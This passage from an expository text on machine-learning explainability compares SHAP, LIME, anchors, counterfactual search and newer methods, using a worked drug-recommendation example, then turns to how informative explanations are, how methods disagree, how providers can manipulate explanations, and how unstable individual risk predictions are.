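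Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the world. In a test with loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then set the top ones to their averages, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is not very surprising, because marginal values for a linear model rank features by how much the score would change if each were set to its average, which is nearly what the test measures. But this is also close to what a refused applicant wants to know.

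Their second test simulated the response of leukaemia cells to a drug, using real measurements of 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response. Here the conditional ranking found more of those 40. The model used a few genes from each correlated group, and a researcher deciding which genes to study next would not want to ignore the others.

Marginal averaging seems the better default for explaining a decision about one person, because that person is asking about the model that made the decision. However, the developers of *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, warn that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. The label "SHAP" can refer to either marginal or conditional averaging. Lundberg and Lee defined their values by conditional averaging but approximated them by assuming that features are independent. According to *Semiparametric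 Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular version for models made of decision trees, use marginal averaging by default.

### Anchors

An *anchor* is a sufficient reason that allows exceptions, written as a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed the method partly because of a weakness of their own LIME, which gives the reader no indication of which other cases an explanation applies to. A rule $R$ that is true of the case $x$ counts as an anchor if its *precision* reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$:

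$$\text{prec}(R) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } R\big) \ge \tau.$$

Here $z$ is a randomly altered copy of the case. Among the rules that pass, the method selects the one with the greatest *coverage*, which is the probability that a random copy satisfies the rule.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates the precision of each candidate by running the model on copies that satisfy it, and takes more samples for candidates that are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step, since the condition that looks best at first may not lead to a good rule. The rule it returns is an anchor with high probability, whereas a verified sufficient reason is guaranteed to be sufficient.

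With the usual precision threshold of 95%, Ana's two minimal sufficient reasons (a high marker A with type I disease, and two high markers) are both anchors. Each has a precision of 100% and covers a quarter of all patients, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. Lowering the threshold to 70% makes "marker B is high" an anchor too, since its precision is 75%. This rule covers twice as many patients as either of the others, so the search could well return it. Ana's explanation would then mention only the marker that had no effect on her score.

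Ribeiro's team tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do, using 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students could answer "I don't know" when unsure. For a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, students who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction for 89% of new cases and were right 68% of the time. Those who had seen one anchor made a prediction for only 43% but were always right. Anchors seem to have helped mainly by showing the students when not to guess. But for a model of re-arrest, both groups were right about 98% of the time, and after a second explanation the LIME group was slightly more accurate on the income model (90% against 87%).

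Anchors can also expose a model's use of a feature it should not use. One anchor showed that the re-arrest model predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Anchors are less useful when the case is close to the model's cut-off. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction listed nine of the twelve facts about him. The anchor was accurate, but it showed little except that almost any change could have reversed the prediction.

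### Counterfactual search

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommended such explanations for automated decisions, partly as grounds for contesting them. Their method looks for an altered case $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ and is as close as possible to the original $x$:

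$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises large changes. The algorithm searches for the best $x'$, then increases $\lambda$ (a penalty weight, unrelated to the $\lambda$ in LIME) and searches again, repeating until the output is close enough to the target.

For Ana, the only single change that reverses the advice is making marker A low. If she had type II disease and a low marker B, the model would not recommend the drug either, even with marker A still high. Any change that reverses the advice must break both of her sufficient reasons, and each of these does. Combining changes can undo their effect. If Ana had a low marker A and type II disease, the model would still recommend the drug, because her high marker B would now count.

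The single change is the shortest explanation of Ana's recommendation, and it is true, but it doesn't mention her disease type, which is the reason marker A counts at all. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving a characteristic unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant to the decision. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the closest one may involve something the person cannot change.

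The meaning of "closest" depends on the distance $d$. Wachter and his co-authors suggest adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. It needs some adjustment for yes/no features, because the median distance is zero whenever more than half of people have the same value.

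They show why this choice matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The network predicted a below-average result for one student, who had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. The search looked for changes that would raise the prediction to average. With ordinary squared distance, which ignores the different scales of the features, it returned an impossible grade average of 8.4. After rescaling, it returned a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 for the same student and model.

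The first version of the search also treated race as a continuous number and proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the search allowed only the two values in the data, every counterfactual for a black student in the paper's examples changed the student's race to white. These counterfactuals are useful evidence that the model's predictions depended on race, but a student could not act on them.

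### Why does marker B get any credit?

Changing marker B has no effect on Ana's score while her disease type stays fixed, yet SHAP gives it a quarter of a point. In the table of orders, marker B adds half a point in the three orders that reveal it before the disease type, and nothing in the other three. In the orders where it adds half a point, the calculation still allows for Ana having type II disease, in which case marker B would matter.

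Amoukou and Brunel, in *Regional Explanations*, prove that this can happen with any *piecewise linear* model, meaning one that divides the possible inputs into regions and uses a different weighted sum in each. The drug model has two regions, one for each disease type. Their theorem covers box-shaped regions and independent features. It shows that a Shapley value adds up contributions from all the regions, including those the case is not in. A feature can therefore get credit even if it has no weight in the formula that produced the prediction and plays no part in deciding which formula applies. This happens even when the calculation is exact and the features are independent.

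Oddly, Ana's Shapley values depend on the proportion of patients who have type II disease, which she doesn't have. Her value for marker B is half that proportion. If the proportion rose from 50% to 90%, her value for marker B would rise from 0.25 to 0.45 and her value for marker A would fall from 0.75 to 0.55, even though neither Ana nor the model had changed.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *VARSHAP*, using three simulated groups of patients. They changed the relationship between features and outcome in one group, then looked at the explanation for a patient in the middle of another group, where the model behaved as before. SHAP's value for the patient's second feature went from positive to negative, while LIME's explanation was more stable.

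### Two alternatives: R-LOCO and VARSHAP

R-LOCO, the regional method of Amoukou and Brunel, first measures how much the prediction error for each case grows when a feature is left out. It then groups cases for which the same features matter, and gives each case the average importance in its group. For squared error, the importance of feature $j$ in group $C$ is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\Big[\big(y - f_{-j}(x)\big)^2 - \big(y - f(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

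where $y$ is the outcome and $f_{-j}$ is a predictor that does without feature $j$. To explain a model's predictions rather than real outcomes, one can use the model's own output as $y$, which makes the second term zero.

For a type I patient, leaving out marker A means predicting 1 when the score is 0 or 2, a squared error of 1. Leaving out marker B makes no difference. Leaving out disease type gives an error of 1 if the markers differ and 0 if they match. Splitting the patients into the two groups that differ most in these errors separates the disease types, and Ana's explanation becomes (1, 0, 0.5), which gives marker B no credit and disease type now gets some. But these values are errors, not parts of her score, so they don't add up to 2 or show whether a feature counted for or against the drug.

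Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on artificial models with known formulas, checking how many of the features that determined each prediction were ranked at the top. On the simplest model, R-LOCO found 97% of them, LIME 53% and SHAP 41%. On the hardest, which included interactions, R-LOCO found 67% and the other two 44% each. When the researchers supplied the correct groups, R-LOCO's result on the hardest model rose to 94%, so the grouping is its main weakness. The grouping fails completely, for instance, on a model that returns $x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ if it's negative, because the squared errors look the same in both regions. Also recording the direction of the errors solves this particular problem.

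These tests count a feature as important only if it appears in the formula for the case's own region, and they ignore the feature that selects the region. SHAP was not designed to find features that are important in this sense, so its low scores confirm that it has a different purpose and are not evidence that it serves that purpose badly.

VARSHAP, the method of Gajewski and colleagues, keeps the Shapley formula but changes what it divides. In place of the expected output, it uses the variance of the output when the features in $S$ stay fixed and the others vary slightly around their actual values:

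$$v(S) = \text{Var}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad X_k \sim \mathcal{N}(x_k,\ \alpha\hat\sigma_k^2).$$

Here $\hat\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of feature $k$ in the training data, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A feature is important if fixing it removes much of the output's variance. The paper proves that squared deviation is the only continuous measure (up to scale) that is zero when the output doesn't vary, treats increases and decreases alike, and adds up over independent sources of variation.

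The drug model's features can't vary slightly, but one can adapt the idea by giving each feature a small chance of switching to its other value. With a 10% chance, marker A accounts for about 95% of the variance removed, marker B for 5% and disease type for less than 1%. With a 50% chance, the neighbourhood includes all patients equally, and the shares are 71%, 21% and 8%. VARSHAP therefore removes most of marker B's credit only if the neighbourhood is small, and somebody has to choose its size, as with LIME.

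Gajewski's group ranked the methods on twelve measures, using three real datasets. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, ahead of 3.74 for the better version of Kernel SHAP and 5.51 for the best version of LIME. But Kernel SHAP came first on three of the six measures of faithfulness, and LIME came first on the other three. VARSHAP led overall because its explanations were simpler and, on most measures, more stable. Like R-LOCO, VARSHAP discards the direction of each effect, which a patient or borrower would usually want to know.

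### The defence of SHAP

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant for a different question. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Shapley values describe how each feature contributes to the prediction's deviation from the global average. Someone who asks why Ana scored a point higher than the average patient is comparing her with a population in which half the patients have type II disease. That person does not know at first which type Ana has, so a high marker B is a reason to expect a higher score.

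This defence is sound, but it makes the comparison group part of the explanation. Comparing Ana only with other type I patients leaves the average score at 1 but changes her Shapley values to (1, 0, 0), so marker B gets no credit. Her doctor already knows her disease type and would normally want this comparison. Similarly, a bank could compare a refused applicant with all its customers or only with those it approved, and the reasons could differ even with the same model and calculation. A list of SHAP values is therefore incomplete without a stated comparison group, and a reader who takes marker B's 0.25 to mean that lowering the marker would lower Ana's score has been misled.

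## How much does such an explanation reveal about the model?

An explanation can be correct about Ana but give her doctor little idea of how the model scores other patients. Suppose the doctor knows only that the model takes in the two markers and the disease type and returns a score of 0 or 2. There are eight kinds of patient, so the model could be any of $2^8 = 256$ functions. Learning that Ana scores 2 leaves 128. From the narrow LIME explanation, with its coefficients of (2, 0, 0), the doctor can also work out the scores of the three kinds of patient who differ from Ana in one feature. The scores of the other four kinds are still unknown, so 16 functions remain possible.

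Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use the same idea to define when an explanation of any model carries information. (Their paper also circulates as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.)

### What makes an explanation informative

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the model could be, given what the reader already knows about it. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contain those that give the right prediction for the case in question, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that give both the right prediction and the same explanation. An explanation is *trivial* if these two sets are identical. It is *informative* if

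$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. To calculate it, draw $n$ cases at random, toss a coin to give each one a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that match:

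$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

For the drug model, a recommendation counts as $+1$ and no recommendation as $-1$, with $n = 1$. If the output for the chosen patient is still open, some function in the set matches the label whatever it is, so the score is 1. If the output is settled, it matches the label half the time, so the score averages 0. The complexity is therefore the proportion of patients whose output is still open. It falls from 7/8 after the prediction to 1/2 after the LIME explanation, so the explanation is informative.

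Counting the functions an explanation rules out would not work for larger sets of functions, because an explanation can rule out infinitely many and still make no practical difference. For example, the output of a decision tree is flat everywhere except at its cut-offs, so learning that the output is flat around a patient rules out only the trees with a cut-off exactly there. The remaining trees can fit noise just as well.

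The definition also differs from faithfulness. An "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it is trivial.

However, an explanation can be informative without being useful to its reader. Ana's Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25, 0), and only one of the 128 remaining functions would give her those values. A doctor who knew how common each feature was could therefore work out the entire drug model from them, but few doctors would try.

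### When explanations reveal nothing

Ana's features are all yes/no answers, so even a small neighbourhood around her contains a large share of all patients. With continuous features, such as blood pressure or income, the neighbourhood can be as small as one likes.

The extreme example is a *gradient*, which measures how steeply the output rises with each feature at exactly the case being explained. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, meaning roughly any function without jumps or sharp corners. They start with whichever function fits the random labels best and bend it in a tiny neighbourhood of the case until it has the required gradient. The randomly drawn cases almost certainly lie outside that neighbourhood, so the function fits them as well as before. The same problem can arise with a function that looks simple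 from a distance, such as a straight line with tiny, steep ripples, because the gradient at a point describes the ripple there rather than the overall slope.

The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP averages over the whole population. With marginal averaging, a patient's Shapley values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the patient. Half of all patients share Ana's high marker A, but hardly any share her cholesterol value if the laboratory measures it to enough decimal places. A very deep decision tree can therefore fit the random labels inside tiny boxes that avoid every case sharing a value with her, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to get the average right. So SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth.

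SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly in an *additive* model, which adds up a separate function of each feature. But if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, even an exact contribution at one cholesterol value may reveal nothing about the contribution at the next value.

The results for the main types of explanation are as follows.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
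|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | gradients are bounded and change gradually |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth |
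| Anchor without exceptions | – | it covers some share of the population |
| Counterfactual, certainly the closest | – | always, for the same trees and continuous functions |

The explanations in the last two rows reveal more because they describe a whole region of cases. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest one, every case closer to the original must get the same output as the original. The usual search algorithms can't guarantee this, so the counterfactuals people receive in practice belong in the fourth row.

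Explanations of real models can still be informative despite these results. Every real tree has a finite depth, and an explanation is informative for anyone who knows a limit on that depth. But as Günther and colleagues acknowledge, the definition only establishes whether an explanation is informative, not how much information it gives. That amount may be tiny for a deep tree. A reader also can't tell from a list of SHAP values whether the model is simple, so someone else has to tell them. Collecting more explanations of the same kind doesn't help either, because uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are combined.

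Günther and colleagues argue that explanations of a single decision inevitably depend on the model's behaviour on other inputs, because all the practical methods probe the model there. This is their reply to the objection that an explanation should justify one decision and is not meant to reveal the whole function. A more practical reply is that people who receive explanations care about other inputs too. A borrower who reads that her income counted against her will want to know what would happen if she earned more.

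### Instability, and explanations that cover a region

An explanation is *unstable* if it changes a lot when the case changes slightly. It can still be accurate if the model itself changes abruptly between similar cases. A patient who differs from Ana only in having type II disease has the same score, but the narrow LIME explanation changes from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0). Both explanations are right, because the model switches markers when the disease type changes. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that instability is unavoidable when a simple model stands in for a complex one, and that in institutions an unstable explanation is worse than none. This seems too strong, although a reader who sees only one explanation doesn't know which other cases it covers.

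In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) keep the 2025 definition and look for ways to supply the missing information. They trained several models to predict heart disease. For one model, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), they compared a patient with the 50 most similar patients in the data. The SHAP value for age was positive for some of these patients and negative for others, even among people of almost the same age.

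Stable SHAP values can mislead too. When the researchers raised a patient's age in a different model and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell, even though the SHAP values for age rose with age among the patient's neighbours, which suggests the opposite. The SHAP values of other features can also change with age, and a plot of the values for age doesn't show this. Such a plot reliably shows how the prediction would change only if the model is additive.

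Their remedy is an *explanation card*, which states how far an explanation holds. In one example, the card advises a refused loan applicant with no savings to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. It says this will work as long as the applicant saves at least that much and doesn't open a checking account. It also says that housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job might. An applicant who needs a few months to save the money will find this much more useful than the counterfactual alone.

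The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region in which it stays valid, and that SHAP values are informative if they come with a region in which they vary little enough. The limit on variation is loose. For outputs between 0 and 1, it is enough that the permitted variations add up to less than the larger of the prediction and one minus the prediction. If a patient's predicted risk is 30%, a total variation of 65 percentage points qualifies, although other patients in the region could then have a predicted risk of 95%. The size of the region and the amount of variation therefore matter more to a reader than whether the explanation counts as informative.

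The cards are also easier to produce for some models than for others. The loan card explains a decision tree, so the researchers could read the region directly from its branches. For SHAP, they checked the patient and the 50 neighbours, which is a reasonable test but doesn't guarantee anything about people in between. They have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

### Asking the model directly

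*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) had already cast doubt on what people can infer from attributions. It covers methods, such as SHAP, that are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and *linear*, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. The paper proves that, for models from a moderately rich class such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at answering questions about the model's behaviour, such as how the output changes near a case, whether the model relies on an irrelevant feature, or what a person could change to get a different result.

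They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. If Ana's doctor wants to know whether a low marker B would change Ana's recommendation, she can run the model once with a low marker B. The Shapley value of 0.25 for marker B suggests the wrong answer. This works well for a doctor or developer who can run the model at will, but someone who has been refused a loan usually can't.

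Researchers have drawn different conclusions from such findings. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, accept that current SHAP scores can mislead decision-makers, but propose to redefine the scores while keeping Shapley values. A new definition may well remove particular errors, but a reader would still need some knowledge of the model to generalise from one case.

### When methods disagree

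A person who doubts one explanation might try a second method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. They hardly ever meant that the numbers differed, since 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods were not comparable. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

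The researchers then applied six methods to models of defendants, borrowers, news articles and pictures. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). Agreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. Disagreement generally seemed to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

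The results for pictures depended heavily on the units of explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which explained the pictures using patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods, which used single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The choice of interpretable representation may thus matter as much as the choice of method, although the two comparisons differed in method as well as in units.

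In a second study, the team showed pairs of explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which one in each pair they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The team had picked the examples to show varying degrees of agreement, so the study is weak evidence of how often methods disagree, but it suggests that experienced users had no good way to resolve a disagreement.

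*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) helps explain why methods disagree. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all approximate the model around a case and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. One method can therefore give (2, 0, 0) for Ana and another (0.75, 0.25, 0) without either being mistaken, so disagreement is poor evidence that a method is broken. But it also lets a bank choose the method after seeing the results, and give the applicant whichever explanation it prefers.

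*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would make a bank's choice of method matter less, but methods can agree and still be inaccurate. For example, LIME and SHAP both give Ana's disease type a score of zero, although it determines which marker counts.

*Collinear* features, which rise and fall almost together, also limit how consistent rankings can be. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. A computer has checked the four-line proof. Suppose two blood values carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. To be faithful to both models, a ranking has to change between them. If it stays the same, it is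 either wrong about one model or leaves the two values unranked. For a patient, leaving them unranked may well be the most honest option.

### Explanations that a provider has manipulated

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers settings where, unlike in the cases so far, the provider of an explanation might try to deceive the recipient because their interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan would rather not help the applicant challenge the refusal, and it controls both the model and the method that explains it.

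Krishna's team reports that Slack and others had shown that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated in this way, which can make a discriminatory model look harmless. One weakness is that these methods run the model on made-up cases. Günther and colleagues show in an example that a developer can change the SHAP values without changing the decision about any real person, by altering the model's outputs for combinations of features that never occur.

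Suppose everyone in a district, and nobody else, banks at a particular branch. A model that refuses people from the district then makes the same decisions as one that refuses customers of the branch. If a lender replaces the first model with the second, SHAP with marginal averaging will attribute none of the decision to the district. The explanation is faithful to the new model, but it hides the fact that the lender still refuses everyone from the district. Conditional averaging would attribute the decision equally to district and branch, so it would be the better choice for an auditor here.

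### Can an outsider check the explanations?

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether outsiders could detect false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. The auditor, such as a regulator or a group of rejected job applicants, has the decision and explanation for each person in a random sample but cannot run the model.

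In the paper's framework, an explanation consists of a region around a person and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. To estimate how many explanations have too high an error rate within their own regions, the auditor needs to see other people who fall inside those regions. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. The paper proves that the number of people the auditor needs can grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and describes an audit that works with about that many.

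This is manageable if every explanation covers at least 1% of applicants. But regions tend to shrink quickly as the number of features grows. The paper constructs an example with $d$ features in which the model's decisions depend on which of three concentric spheres a case lies on. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that limit is less than one person in a billion, so no group of applicants could check the explanation.

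The example is artificial, and the general result describes a worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors for data with few features can be both useful and auditable, because the method looks for rules that cover many people. Their framework doesn't include SHAP, because a SHAP explanation has no definite region or rule to test, which is hardly an advantage. An explanation could also pass the audit by matching the model's decisions and still mislead in some other way.

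They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who can choose the inputs can create as many test cases inside a region as needed, instead of waiting for real applicants who fall within it. Companies often treat their models as trade secrets, so they are more likely to give this access to a regulator than to publish the model.

### The case for readable models

Using readable models for high-stakes decisions, as Rudin advises, avoids many of these difficulties. If a court can read all the rules for predicting an arrest, nobody has to infer them from explanations or choose between methods that disagree.

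Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong about some inputs. The findings on informativeness add to the case against such explanations, because even a correct one may reveal nothing about the model unless the reader knows that the model is simple or how widely the explanation applies. If the model is simple enough, publishing it may be easier than explaining its predictions.

A model can be mathematically simple without being readable. Günther and colleagues mention accurate image classifiers whose outputs curve only gently. Gradients are informative about such functions, even though nobody could read a network with millions of parameters. Post-hoc explanations are therefore still useful for some models that Rudin's approach can't easily replace.

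The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models are less accurate. The gap in accuracy was small in the comparison described earlier, but it will vary from task to task. An institution can measure it before choosing by training both kinds of model on its own data. If the readable model does about as well, the case for the black box is weak. If the readable model is clearly worse at detecting a fatal disease, many patients would reasonably prefer the black box.

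Leonelli has more recently replied that large language models have made Rudin's choice unavailable in many fields. No decision tree can do the work of a language model that reads letters and medical notes. Leonelli agrees with Rudin about post-hoc explanations, arguing that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This is fair for LIME but less so for SHAP, whose exact values are calculated from the model's outputs by a fixed formula.

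Leonelli's alternative is to let the language model read the documents but not draw the conclusion. In a benefits office, for instance, it would extract an applicant's employment status, income, residency and contribution record. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then work out whether the person qualifies. Experts would specify the network in advance, so an applicant could object to a particular link in it.

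This is close to Rudin's advice, applied to the final step of the decision. The earlier step remains opaque, and if the language model misreads somebody's employment status, the network may apply valid logic to a false fact. Leonelli proposes that the network check the extracted facts for consistency, but acknowledges that translating language reliably into the network's variables is still unsolved. Where the data are already a table of blood values or debts, as in most of the examples above, language models don't prevent a hospital or bank from using a readable model.

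## How firm is the individual prediction that is being explained?

A readable model lets people check how it reached a prediction, but another equally accurate model might have made a different prediction for the same person. In that case, even a perfectly faithful explanation accounts for only one of several defensible predictions. How much this matters depends on how often equally accurate models disagree and which people they disagree about.

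### What does "your risk is 11%" mean?

Suppose a doctor tells a woman with a swollen leg that her risk of a blood clot is 11%. She either has a clot or doesn't, so the figure describes a group of people like her rather than her own leg. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains such figures by imagining 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient. Here the model predicts that 11 of them would have a clot and 89 wouldn't, and the doctor can't tell whether she is one of the 11.

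It is hard to decide which characteristics to match. The woman belongs to many groups, such as women, people over 60 and people with cancer, and each has its own rate of clots. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces it to John Venn, who wrote about it in 1866.

The drug model illustrates the problem if the outcome to predict is a score of 2. Half of all type I patients have this outcome, as do 75% of patients with high marker B and all type I patients with high marker A. Ana belongs to all three groups, and all three figures are correct.

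Using everything known about Ana solves the problem in her case because there are only eight kinds of patient. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, explain that this fails for real people because a group that matches someone's age, blood pressure, weight, job and vaccination history soon has too few members to estimate a rate from. Somebody has to leave features out, and different choices generally lead to different rates.

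Two models that are about equally good overall can give the same person very different predictions. Stern reports a comparison by Lemeshow and others of two models that predict death in intensive care, applied to 11,320 patients. The models were about equally good by the usual measures, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But for 19.8% of patients the two predictions differed by more than 20 points, and for another 19.1% by between 10 and 20. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

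Stern also gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three of six patients will have an event. A method splits them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. Nine different splits fit this description, all equally accurate, and no patient is in the same group in all nine.

Stern suggests that people have no unique true risk. The example doesn't establish this, since a method that picked out exactly the right three patients would beat all nine. But as Roth and colleagues point out, outcomes alone can't settle the question. If it rains on half of all days, with no pattern, the records would look the same whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or each day's weather was fixed in advance.

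The philosopher Alan Hájek concluded that a probability always depends on how one describes the event. Stern similarly recommends speaking of a person's risk *given* certain risk factors. This is good advice, but specifying the risk factors doesn't determine a unique probability. Höltgen (2026) observes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that two mortality tables can give different rates for the same description of a person.

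### Same patients, same features, different risks

In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model on the same records, from 6,087 people with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can kill if it travels to the lungs. Ultrasound had found a clot in 1,146 of them (19%). Every model used the same six features: age, sex, a blood test called D-dimer, previous thrombosis, active cancer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely.

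Three of the models had an AUC of 0.84, so each ranked a patient with a thrombosis above a patient without it 84% of the time. Two were versions of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the third was a neural network.

For patient 195, three of the five models gave risks of 0.028, 0.012 and 0.011. The usual threshold for diagnosis is 0.02, because missing a thrombosis is dangerous, so the first model would classify this patient as having a thrombosis and the other two would not. The remaining two models, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82, gave risks of 0.00 and 0.10. For another patient, the five risks ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, but all were above the threshold, so the decision would be the same.

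AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every risk would leave it unchanged. A model also needs good *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk should have the outcome. Yusufujiang and colleagues caution that part of the variation across the five models comes from poor calibration, particularly in the two with lower AUCs, but add that risks also differed between models with similar calibration.

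Judging by their own figures, calibration seems to matter even for the best three models. The model that gave patient 195 a risk of 0.028 put all 6,087 patients above the threshold, so it could not have ruled out a thrombosis in anybody. About 5% of the patients to whom the neural network gave a risk below 2% did have a thrombosis, so those risks were too low on average. Patient 195 is therefore a better example of how little AUC reveals than of a choice between three equally good answers.

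Developers can fix the cause of some disagreements between models. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) built a series of models that predict heart disease and stroke. They began with the features of QRISK2, a tool that British doctors used to decide whom to offer statins, and added more at each step. The first model gave some women a risk of 9–10%, just below the threshold for statins. For 95% of these women, the last model gave a risk between 4.4% and 16.3%. The two models scored almost the same on standard performance measures.

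The largest source of these changes was that the first model left out the date, although the disease was becoming rarer by about 4% a year. A developer can correct this, and it is worth doing. The researchers estimated that the choice of model could affect whether 3.8 million people in the UK qualify for statins.

### What if the developers had collected different data?

Even one technique with one set of features can produce many models, because the result depends on which patients were in the training data. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, describe how to measure this *instability* without collecting more data. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the existing patients, allowing repeats, and builds a new model in the same way. After at least 200 repetitions, each patient has a set of predictions.

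If a decision depends on a threshold, the developer can then calculate a *classification instability index* for each person. With $B$ new models, an original prediction $\hat p_i$ for person $i$, and new predictions $\hat p_{1i}, \dots, \hat p_{Bi}$, it is

$$\frac{1}{B}\,\left|\{b : \hat p_{bi} \text{ and } \hat p_i \text{ are on different sides of the threshold}\}\right|.$$

An index of 0.2 means that one in five of the new models would have classified the person differently.

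Riley's team tried this on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. When the model was trained on 40,830 patients, someone with an original risk of 0.2 had alternative risks of 0.15 to 0.25. Training on a random 500 of those patients widened the range to about 0 to 0.8. At a threshold of 0.1, some people with an original risk of 0.2 had an index of 15–20%. The AUC would not have shown this problem, as it was slightly higher for the smaller dataset (0.82 against 0.80).

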